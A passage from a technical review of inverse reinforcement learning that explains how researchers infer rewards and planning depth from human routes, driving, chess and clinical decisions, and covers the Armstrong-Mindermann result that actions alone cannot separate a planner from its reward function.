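The second step credits a junction with all the good routes that start there, while an ordinary planner counts only the best one. If two routes from a junction are each worth −5, an ordinary planner values the junction at −5, but the formula gives $-5+\ln 2$, or about −4.3. Within the horizon, the model traveller chooses among all the alternatives at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. After $H$ steps, the traveller follows the best route.

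Several older methods are special cases of this one. With an unlimited horizon it becomes a faster version of maximum entropy IRL, and with $H=1$ it becomes the model of Ramachandran and Amir. Even at $H=1$ the traveller knows the best way to the destination, and a large reward 50 junctions away affects the first turn, so the horizon has little to do with short-sightedness. Barnes and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by MacGlashan and Littman (2015), which treats reward beyond the horizon as zero.

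A horizon of ten gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with standard maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider every route within some distance and approximate beyond it, but the evidence for this is thin. Their method exactly reproduced 15.9% more driving routes than a hand-tuned baseline, and 24.1% more routes for mopeds and other two-wheelers, but it beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% and 0.2%. They also counted results as statistically significant at a $p$-value below 0.122, a looser standard than the usual 0.05.

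Most of the improvement over the baseline came from a more flexible reward function. In nine test cities, the baseline reproduced 42.7% of the driving routes, and the new method with a simple linear reward reproduced 45.5%. With a neural network and a separate adjustment for every road segment, the new method reproduced 50.3%, while unlimited-horizon IRL with the same reward reached 50.1%. Some of those adjustments don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a street as private because of a gate that never closed, and the fitted reward compensated with a large bonus for using the street.

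### A depth for every state

Fitting a single planning horizon to a person misses changes in how far they look ahead. Someone crossing an empty road may plan several lanes ahead, but attend only to the next second when a car approaches. Earlier attempts to infer a person's limits mostly assumed that those limits were constant. Kim and colleagues cite Felso and Lieder (2022), who fit one planning depth per person, and Tian and colleagues (2021), who infer a level of reasoning from driving data and hold it fixed along each trajectory. Kim and colleagues also cite Banerjee and colleagues (2025), who infer biases in what people attend to.

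Yao and colleagues (2024) instead infer a discount rate for each agent along with a reward that all the agents share. A steep discount resembles a short horizon but isn't equivalent to one. With a discount rate of 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value, so a reward of 5,000 there still outweighs an immediate reward of 1. A planner that adds up only the next five steps of reward would miss the later reward, however large it was. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount rate reproduces a sum that stops after a fixed number of steps.

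Their own method, State-Conditional AIRL, builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL). In AIRL, one neural network learns to distinguish a person's recorded actions from those of an artificial policy, and the reward comes from that network's scores. The policy learns to earn this reward, and as it does so its actions become harder to tell from the person's. Kim and colleagues train four policies for each participant. All four share one reward, but policy $\pi^h$ learns from an explicit sum over only $h$ steps,

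$$G_t^{(h)}=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}),$$

and uses its own learned estimate, $V^h$, for everything later. $V^h$ therefore does the job of an evaluation function at the point where the explicit sum stops. A further network, the router, then gives each depth a probability in each state:

$$P(a|s)=\sum_h p(h|s)\,\pi^h(a|s).$$

This is the sum over budgets again, with weights that depend on the situation.

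Kim and colleagues applied the method to two video-game tasks. In one, 52 people crossed roads with moving traffic, and the policies had depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the depths were 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's in episodes held out from training:

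| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, no limit on depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing task, a single depth of five steps accounted for more than half of the improvement over standard AIRL. Letting the mixture vary by state mattered more on the highway.

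Plain imitation predicts better than all the reward-learning models because it learns to predict actions directly rather than through an inferred reward. On the highway, participants did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out steps, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would do as well as plain imitation and better than every model that learns a reward.

"Depth" also has a weaker meaning here than in four-in-a-row. Each of the four policies is a network that maps the current state straight to action probabilities without searching, and $h$ affects only how it was trained. Kim and colleagues show that if $V^h$ were exact, the training signal would be the same on average at every depth. The policies differ because their estimates of later reward are imperfect. The researchers therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting participants under time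 pressure.

#### How stable the inferred depth is

Near cars, the inferred depth is about 0.4 steps lower for pedestrians and about 0.7 steps higher for drivers than in safe situations. The size of this shift differs between people, and Kim and colleagues checked whether each person's shift stayed the same when they retrained the whole model from a different random start. For pedestrians, the rankings of participants by shift correlated at about 0.5 between training runs. For highway drivers, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.28, depending on how long the router trained, so a driver with a large shift in one run could easily have a small one in the next. They therefore average each person's shift over three runs.

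They also generated artificial behaviour from the fitted models and inferred the depths again, keeping the four policies fixed. The new rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.77 for drivers. The router can recover depth reasonably well when it has the right policies, which suggests that much of the instability on the highway comes from retraining the policies. The test does not rule out the possibility that inferred depth shifts because a person becomes more erratic near a car while planning just as far ahead.

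Drivers who described themselves as more impulsive in their movements had larger averaged shifts, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores in the game. The correlation for pedestrians was weaker and could have arisen by chance.

#### What happens to the reward

Modelling depth changed the inferred reward only modestly. Across actions and states, the rewards from State-Conditional AIRL and standard AIRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of State-Conditional AIRL with different random starts had correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87, only slightly higher. The inferred reward may depend little on how planning is modelled, or both methods may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues do not treat the inferred reward as a true reward that the data could identify.

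Both methods separate what people seem to want from what they do at a given moment. The researchers divided crossing situations into ten kinds, according to whether the person was on the road and how close the cars were. Both inferred rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. This is consistent with people wanting to cross but waiting because a car is coming. Standard AIRL also produced this result, so it does not depend on the limits on depth.

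The inferred depth can't improve the reward estimate if the reward is learned first. Kim and colleagues learn the reward while giving all four depths equal weight in every state, and fit the router only afterwards. If a pedestrian looks less far ahead near cars, the router can detect it, but the reward is already fixed and can't be corrected. The chess study has the same limitation, since its value function was complete before anyone estimated a budget.

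Kim and colleagues also tried training the router and the policies together. The jointly trained model matched 72.6% of pedestrians' actions on the training episodes, compared with 76.8% for the model trained in two stages. They suggest that when the router and the policies change at the same time, each policy has to learn from a shifting signal. Joint fitting has worked better with fewer unknowns. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a player's evaluation function and search together in their four-in-a-row model, after first reducing the evaluation function to five features, which they chose by hand and by comparing models.

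## The case that actions cannot separate evaluation from search

Van Opheusden and colleagues could fit a player's evaluation function and search together because their model tightly constrained both. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if an observer instead allows any evaluation function and any way of planning with it, the actions provide no information about the evaluation function. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not help.

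### Any reward function fits any policy

Their observer has the easiest possible job. It already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, so it can predict every action and has nothing to gain from watching longer. It also knows how the world responds to actions. All that remains is to split the policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ such that

$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function belongs to a compatible pair. For any $R$, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R)=\pi$. The proof assumes only that the planner takes $R$ as input, so it also applies to an evaluation function $V$.

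Three compatible pairs exist for every policy:

| Reward function | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | The agent wants nothing |
| 1 for the action the agent takes in each state, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| −1 for the action the agent takes in each state, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The agent dislikes everything it does |

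These pairs are degenerate, since each puts the whole policy into either the planner or the reward function. But an observer can also take a sensible explanation and reverse it. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats a reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

If a policy fits someone who wants $R$ and plans fairly well, it also fits someone who wants the opposite and plans correspondingly badly.

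Armstrong and Mindermann give a less bizarre example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She can fold or call, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confident play that he does hold them. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both explain the call. Anyone who knew Alice would watch her in other hands, for instance when she could see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann grant this, but point out that drawing a conclusion from those hands already requires assuming a good deal about how people think.

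A helper that picks the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Regret is the reward a helper could have obtained for the person minus the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) showing that, whatever a helper does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which. If it always presses the same button, its regret may be 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

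IRL has a more familiar ambiguity, which is much narrower. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states it for a noisily optimal agent whose transitions and discount rate the observer knows. Two reward functions then produce the same policy exactly when some function $\Phi$ of the state satisfies

$$R_2(s,a)=R_1(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s).$$

Each step adds a reward for the state the agent enters and subtracts one for the state it leaves, so over a long run the extra terms cancel and the agent has no reason to act differently. An observer can reduce this ambiguity by watching the agent in worlds with different transitions. When the planner is also unknown, watching the agent in more worlds may not help, because the table's first planner can return the right policy for each of them.

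### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether an observer can do the same. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, written $K_L(p,R)$ for a programming language $L$. Their argument has three steps:

1. Start with the simplest pair compatible with the policy. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns its program into a program for the policy.
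2. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any pair in the table. For the first pair they amount to "ignore the reward function and return this policy".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant $c$ longer than the simplest pair.

A similar argument covers the reversed pair, which needs only two minus signs. If $(p,R)$ has a short program, so does $(-p,-R)$.

For example, the four-in-a-row model, written as a program, contains a search procedure and a list of weights. One programmer might pass the weights to the search as an input and call them the evaluation function. Another might write the same numbers into the search procedure and give it an empty input. The two programs have nearly the same length and make the same moves. Either can be used to predict moves, but someone who wants to give the player's evaluation function to a stronger planner would get the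 weights from the first program and nothing from the second.

More data also doesn't correct a poor starting preference between compatible pairs of evaluation function and search, because the pairs all predict the same actions. Suppose an observer halves the prior probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. An explanation ten bits longer than its rival then starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000. In ordinary prediction, data would soon outweigh those odds if the longer explanation predicted better. Between two compatible pairs, the odds stay the same however many actions the observer sees.

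Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove every part of the argument:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Proved, provided the observer allows every planner |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair | Proved for languages in which the operations above are short |
| The reversed pair is about as simple as the original | Proved on the same condition |
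| The explanation people would find reasonable is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

The condition on the language matters because program length depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function, and every other pair takes a very long program. Choosing the simplest pair in that language would give the right answer. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore restricts its claim to "reasonable" languages, and acknowledges that there is no settled definition of "reasonable". This restriction weakens the claim little in practice, because a language that made the correct pair short would have to contain the answer already.

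The conjecture is the weakest part. One argument for it is that a reasonable account of a person includes many facts about their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that judgements of what is irrational vary across cultures and even within one person over time, so any account contains choices that behaviour does not determine. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

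These arguments make it plausible that the reasonable account is complex. The question is whether it is longer than the shortest program that generates human behaviour, which is also complex. If people choose by searching with something like an evaluation function, that program might contain the same search and function. The reasonable account could then be the simplest pair, with the degenerate pairs slightly longer because they are built from it. The proofs don't rule this out, but the observer would be relying on a difference of a few instructions, which a different choice of programming language could reverse.

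Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising programs that take long to run seems to disfavour the table's second pair, since its planner has to run the observed policy once for every action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way around the penalty, in which the planner reads the code of the reward function, identifies what it does and runs the policy only once. The pair with zero reward avoids the penalty without this workaround. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still admit mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

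### Unlimited data

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He describes an "easy goal inference problem", in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, in any reasonable form. He considers the problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

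Christiano argues that the observer has no standard for judging a model of human error. Machine learning can improve a model's predictions of behaviour, but accurate predictions don't show which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Looking for what the brain is "really" optimising doesn't help either, since the most principled answer is probably reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's goals. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

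He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, and the success with taxi drivers and map users is consistent with this. He doubts that the approach extends to designing a city or running a company.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of why more data of the same kind makes no difference. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records, but the person prefers action $a_0$ in one and $a_1$ in the other. Any method that uses only the records behaves identically in both worlds. Its probabilities of choosing $a_0$ and $a_1$ add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Reliable statements from the person, experiments, or a justified reason to rule out one of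 the worlds could each resolve the ambiguity.

The same problem arises when the agent chooses with some randomness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare options in pairs. In its model, the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij}=\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij},$$

where $v_i$ is how much the person values option $i$, $\beta_{ij}$ is how much attention they pay to the comparison, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default pull towards $i$. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, which makes the log-odds about 1. They may value tea 1 unit more, with full attention ($\beta=1$) and no default. They may also value coffee 3 units more and have a habit of reaching for tea worth 4. Or they may pay no attention at all and choose entirely by habit, like the planner that ignores its reward function. For any values and any amounts of attention, some set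 of defaults fits the data perfectly. If the observer rules out defaults, the choices do reveal which drink the person prefers, but not by how much, because attention can still vary from one comparison to the next.

### A deeper search or a better evaluation

A fixed environment leaves an ambiguity even between two ordinary agents. The problem therefore doesn't depend on agents who want nothing or who fail at everything they attempt, whom a critic can fairly dismiss as implausible.

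Take an agent that looks $d$ steps ahead, considers every continuation and scores the states where it stops with $V$. Suppose no reward arrives along the way. Write $TV$ for the scores after one step of search:

$$(TV)(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

In a state where the game ends, $TV$ is simply $V$. Applying $T$ repeatedly carries scores back from further ahead, so the $d$-step planner gives action $a$ the value

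$$Q_d(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,(T^{d-1}V)(s').$$

A second agent looks only one step ahead but scores states with $W=T^{d-1}V$. It gives action $a$ the value $\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,W(s')$, which is the same value the first agent gives it. This holds for every action in every state, so the two agents also make mistakes with the same probabilities under the softmax rule. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) states the equivalence with rewards and discounting included.

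At the fork between L and R, suppose the game ends after two steps. The two evaluation functions are then:

| State | Two-step planner's $V$ | One-step planner's $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_L$ | 3 | 4 |
| $s_R$ | 2 | 9 |
| $s_L'$ | 4 | 4 |
| $s_R'$ | 9 | 9 |

The two-step planner compares 4 with 9, as before, and the one-step planner's own scores for $s_L$ and $s_R$ are also 4 and 9. With $\beta=1$, each takes R with probability 0.993. An observer could not tell them apart from any number of choices at this fork, even though their evaluation functions rank $s_L$ and $s_R$ in opposite orders.

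Agents of both kinds exist. Efroni and colleagues describe TDLeaf, a method that Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver introduced in 1999, which trains a program's evaluation function on the values its own search returns. As training goes on, the function comes to include some of what the program used to find by searching. People probably do something similar when they learn to recognise a bad position that they once had to calculate.

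A one-step planner with the right evaluation function can imitate a two-step planner, but a two-step planner can't always imitate a one-step planner. Suppose two states both lead only to the same third state. A two-step planner must value them equally, because it scores only the third state. If the agent clearly prefers one of them, it can't be looking exactly two steps ahead. Watching an agent in one environment can therefore show that it isn't a deep planner of this kind, but can never show that it looks more than one step ahead.

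Reward and evaluation can also trade places. The function $\Phi$ that makes no difference to an agent with unlimited foresight does make a difference to one that adds up only $h$ steps of reward. As Kim and colleagues show, the extra terms then sum to

$$\gamma^h\,\Phi(s_{t+h})-\Phi(s_t).$$

The second term is the same whatever the agent does next. The first term scores the state where the sum stops, as an evaluation function does. An agent with the altered rewards and no evaluation function therefore acts like one with the original rewards that uses $\Phi$ as its evaluation function. Kim and colleagues separate the two by assuming that $\Phi$ is zero in their shared reward.

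### What separates the two planners

The one-step planner's $W$ has the environment's layout built into it, so the two planners can choose different actions if the layout changes. Suppose $s_R$ leads to two states, one scored 9 and the other 1, and someone blocks the path to the state scored 9. The two-step planner now compares 4 for L with 1 for R and takes L. The one-step planner still scores $s_R$ at 9 and takes R.

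Other changes to the fork also separate them. The table gives the probability that each planner takes R, or the state that looks like $s_R$, with $\beta=1$:

| Situation | Two steps with $V$ | One step with $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original fork | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Path to the state scored 9 blocked | 0.047 | 0.993 |
| Time to look only one step ahead | 0.269 | 0.993 |
| States that look like $s_L$ and $s_R$ but end the game | 0.269 | 0.993 |

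If the agent takes L when the path is blocked, that single choice makes the two-step explanation about 140 times more likely relative to the one-step explanation. But each test works only under a condition the observer has to assume.

*Changed transitions.* Blocking the path separates the two planners only if the agent knows about the block and its evaluation function stays the same. A two-step planner that hasn't noticed the block will still take R, and a one-step agent that learns from experience will lower its score for $s_R$ after a few disappointments and then act like the two-step planner. An observer can even keep the one-step explanation without assuming any learning, by including the state of the path in the description of $s_R$, with one score for "open" and another for "blocked". The drawback of this explanation is that it needs new scores for every change, while the two-step planner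 uses one $V$ throughout.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists infer preferences largely to predict how people will respond to policies nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used those estimates to simulate the effects of lower taxes. Even if two households bought the same cars under the old tax, one that works out years of running costs should respond to a tax cut as soon as it hears of it, while one that follows a rule of thumb formed under the old tax may take longer.

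The last row of the table, which restricts the class of evaluation functions, describes the earlier test with a second fork. That test works only if states that look alike get the same score. The inferred search depth means less as the evaluation function becomes more flexible, because a term for "about to be checkmated in three" can replace a search.

*Varied thinking time.* Like the timed four-in-a-row games, this test assumes that time pressure changes the search but not the evaluation function. Kim and colleagues cite Keramati and colleagues (2016), who found that people planned less deeply under time pressure. They also found that a mixture of strategies that planned to different depths for the same reward explained people's choices better than any single strategy did. This supports the assumption that the goal stays fixed while the depth changes. Attention may change too, as it apparently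 did in the four-in-a-row games.

Some planning depths are hard to distinguish even when the evaluation is known. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) models an investor and a trustee in a ten-round game. Simulated players who planned seven rounds ahead behaved almost identically to those who planned nine ahead, perhaps partly because neither could plan past the end of the game. The researchers therefore considered only horizons of zero, two and seven, using seven to represent all horizons from four to nine.

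### Replies to the impossibility result

One reply is that IRL methods don't allow every planner, but choose one, or a small family, before they look at the data. Rohin Shah, who worked on learning people's planning biases, said on the podcast AXRP that a usable model of people mainly has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. That requirement excludes the planner that ignores its reward and the one that picks the worst action.

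An assumption about the agent's rationality cannot rule out the pair of planner and reward function in which the agent wants to do exactly what it does, because that agent is perfectly rational. The observer also has to restrict the reward function, for example by letting it depend only on where the agent ends up or on a few features. Even then, as Ng and Russell found, a constant reward fits the agent's actions unless the observer also assumes that its usual actions are strictly better than the alternatives.

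Stronger assumptions about the agent let the observer learn more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over time, the observer can infer the agent's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. The agent need not show how it ranks the actions it rejects. If the observer assumes that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, the observer can recover the reward function to within an error that depends on how often the agent visited each state.

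Restricting the planner is a sound answer to the theorem, because the theorem assumes that any planner is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also recommend such restrictions, which they call normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones will let data settle the rest. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Actions can still count against a particular restriction, as when a chess player misses a long combination far more often than any Boltzmann model allows. But the misfit does not show whether the observer should change the planner or the reward function, and a good fit does not show that both are right.

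Another reply is that people plan in much the same way across tasks, so an observer can combine evidence from several tasks. This works well against the ambiguity about depth, because one $V$ and one search have to explain every version of the fork. But it does not defeat the theorem, because if a planner $p$ and a list of reward functions explain a person's behaviour in 100 tasks, then $-p$ and the negatives of those functions explain it too.

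The notion of "the same planner" is also less clear than it seems. Shah pointed out to Filan that a single planner can contain a separate rule for each task, and technically still be one planner. To exclude it, the observer has to ask for a reasonably simple planner, which brings simplicity back in. Shah accepts this, since without some such preference nobody could infer that the sun will rise tomorrow. Simplicity does help once something else has fixed the direction of the person's preferences. If the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, the reversed planner fails there, because it would have produced different behaviour. That knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the actions. (When Shah and his colleagues tried to learn planners and reward functions from simulated behaviour with no such help, the inferred rewards were worth about zero on average.)

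A third response is to state the assumptions openly and give up the claim to have found what is in the agent's head. Jarrett and colleagues do this in inverse decision modelling. They divide everything that shapes a planner's behaviour into two groups. The researcher fixes the settings in the normative group, $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, and infers those in the descriptive group, $\theta_{\text{desc}}$, by looking for the values that best reproduce the behaviour:

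$$\theta_{\text{desc}}^*=\arg\min_{\theta_{\text{desc}}}\;\mathcal{G}\big(\phi_{\text{demo}},\,F(\theta_{\text{norm}},\theta_{\text{desc}})\big).$$

Here $F$ is the planner, $\phi_{\text{demo}}$ is the observed behaviour and $\mathcal{G}$ measures how far the model's behaviour is from it. Ordinary IRL is the case where the researcher fixes the planner and infers the reward function. The researcher can also fix the reward function and infer the planner, to see how someone falls short of a goal they are supposed to have. Jarrett and colleagues present the results as "as-if" interpretations of behaviour and make no claim about the processes that produced it.

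The researchers' main example is a simulated doctor who can keep testing a patient or give a diagnosis. Each test costs 1 and is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10, and a wrong one costs 36. If half of all patients are ill, two positive tests make illness about 84% likely, and three make it about 93% likely. A doctor without biases waits for three. The researchers simulated two doctors who diagnose after two positive tests. One reads too much into each test, while the other reads the tests correctly but needs less evidence before deciding.

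Bayesian IRL attributed both doctors' behavior to a weaker aversion to wrong diagnoses than they actually had. It estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the reward for a correct one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second, when the true figure was 3.6, and it could not tell the doctors apart. When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the penalties and rewards at their true values and inferred the biases instead, their method identified which doctor had which bias. The simulated doctors came from the same family of models that the method fits, so the test does not show that real doctors have these biases.

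The researchers also applied the method to real decisions about 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The model defines optimism as how much a doctor overrates the evidence from tests, and by that measure doctors appeared much less optimistic when the patient was over 75. These estimates depend on the rewards the researchers chose, which were a penalty of 1 for a brain scan and a reward of 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty.

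Inverse decision modelling addresses a different question from the theorem. A researcher who fixes the reward function learns how a doctor departs from that standard, but not whether the doctor shares it. This is useful for a hospital that already knows what it wants from its staff. A system meant to infer what people want has no such standard to fix, so it has to make assumptions about the planner instead. Jarrett and colleagues leave open how many of the inferred settings behaviour can determine, even after the researcher has fixed the rest.

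## Reporting every evaluation function that fits

An observer who cannot tell which of many evaluation functions an agent uses can report every function that fits the agent's actions. Most researchers who do this also avoid modeling how the agent searches. They assume only that the agent's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the most it could earn.

Every flaw in the agent's planning then counts as lost reward, whether the agent stopped its search early, overlooked a continuation or scored positions badly. But the observer no longer learns about the evaluation function itself, because the set contains reward functions, as in the models that treat the agent as optimal.

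### From no error to a bounded error

For an agent that makes no mistakes, the *feasible set* is the set of all reward functions that make its policy optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give a recipe for all of its members, which they credit to Metelli and colleagues (2021). Choose a value $v(s)$ for every state and a penalty $\zeta(s,a)\ge 0$ for every action the agent never takes, with $\zeta=0$ for the actions it does take. Then

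$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')-\zeta(s,a).$$

The terms in $v$ are a familiar source of ambiguity, because the rewards they add on entering and leaving states cancel out. The penalties are a second source, because an agent that never takes an action does not reveal how bad it thinks that action is.

Kim (not the Kim who studied pedestrians' foresight), Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the definition to cases where no demonstrator acts optimally. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a demonstrator spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Its average reward is $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, and its loss is how far this falls below the highest average any policy could earn. The feasible set contains every reward function $r$ under which the loss is at most $\varepsilon$. The rewards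 must also be non-negative and sum to 1, because otherwise the observer could bring the loss below any positive $\varepsilon$ by shrinking them all.

With several demonstrators $k$, each with its own bound $\varepsilon_k$, a reward function is feasible exactly when some state values $v$ satisfy

$$v(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s)-\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a)\;\le\;\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k,$$

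where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The first line makes $v$ at least as high as anything an agent could earn, and the second puts each demonstrator within $\varepsilon_k$ of that ceiling. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a standard solver can explore the set without working out the best policy for each candidate reward.

### Two demonstrators and two actions

Suppose Ana faces a single state with two actions whose rewards sum to 1, and let $x=r_1-r_2$ be the advantage of action 1. She picks action 1 80% of the time, and the observer believes she gives up at most 0.05 on average. If action 1 is better, she gives up $x$ on one choice in five, so $0.2x\le 0.05$ and $x$ is at most 0.25. If action 2 is better, she gives up $-x$ on four choices in five, so $x$ is at least $-0.0625$.

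Ben picks each action half the time and has the same bound. His loss is half the difference between the rewards, whichever is larger, so $x$ lies between $-0.1$ and 0.1. Together the two leave

$$-0.0625\;\le\; x\;\le\; 0.1.$$

The observer has learned that the actions are worth nearly the same, but not which is better. A Boltzmann model would infer from Ana's choices alone that she prefers action 1. With the bounds used here, even more demonstrators of the same kind would not determine the sign of $x$. An agent that values both actions equally loses nothing whichever it takes, so $x=0$ satisfies every bound. If each $\varepsilon_k$ is above zero, small positive and negative values of $x$ do too.

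Reporting every evaluation function that fits is useful when a search fails badly. The chess player who could win a rook or a pawn took the rook 98% of the time in the easy position but 30% of the time in the hard one. Suppose the observer knows that this player loses at most 0.1 points on average in the easy position and at most 3 in the hard one. The observer can then infer that the rook's advantage over the pawn is between −0.1 and 5 points from the easy position, and between −10 and 4.3 from the hard one. Together, these limit the advantage to between −0.1 and 4.3, a range that contains the true value of 4. The observer can find this range without knowing what makes the second position hard.

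### What another demonstrator adds

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set would make the new demonstrator lose more than the stated bound. Before Ben was added, $x$ could have been 0.25, and he would have lost 0.125 under that reward. If the bound had been 0.125 or more, his choices would not have excluded any rewards.

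Poiani and colleagues had already studied this effect with one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some trainees. A trainee who drives exactly like the professional adds no information, but one who drives differently and is almost as fast shows that the options the professional rejected cannot be much worse than the chosen ones.

Kim and colleagues drop the assumption that the expert is optimal. They measure how misleading the remaining rewards can be by the largest loss that truly optimal behaviour would suffer under any reward in the set. They prove two guarantees, both of which assume that the stated bounds are true.

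One guarantee applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The measure is then at most the distance between the mixture and optimal behaviour, plus the mixture's average $\varepsilon$. If action 1 really is better in the example, Ana's distance of 0.4 and her bound of 0.05 give a guarantee of 0.45. The measure is actually 0.0625, so the guarantee can be very loose.

The other guarantee requires demonstrators varied enough that, under any seriously wrong reward, at least one of them would lose more than its stated bound. None of them has to be close to optimal. But that demonstrator's bound must be nearly tight, meaning that under a correct reward it loses about as much as the observer stated. A generous $\varepsilon$ is safe, but with it this guarantee may no longer hold.

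### Comparison with methods that return one reward

Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum entropy IRL fails no matter how good the best demonstrator is. One demonstrator nearly always takes the right action, and many others always take the wrong one. The bad demonstrators have $\varepsilon=1$, so their actions rule out no rewards and the feasible set depends only on the good demonstrator. Maximum entropy IRL adds up everyone's log-likelihood, so enough bad demonstrators outweigh the good one. If it assigns $\beta=5$ to the good demonstrator and $\beta=1$ to each bad one, then by their formula 13 bad ones are enough to make the fitted reward favour the wrong action by at least 0.5.

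Their example against ranking methods, which learn a reward from judgements that one demonstration is better than another, has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two mostly take the second best, and the fourth always takes the worst. The ranking method receives only the judgements that each of the first three is better than the fourth. It gives all the reward to the second-best action, which appears in most of the comparisons. But the feasible-set method's input includes the fact that one demonstrator is optimal, while the ranking method's input omits that this demonstrator is better than the middle two. The example therefore partly measures the value of that extra information.

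In the experiments, the demonstrators were ignorant rather than careless. The first used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and otherwise took the best route that ignored them, much like a planner whose search skips certain continuations. The table gives the loss of truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better:

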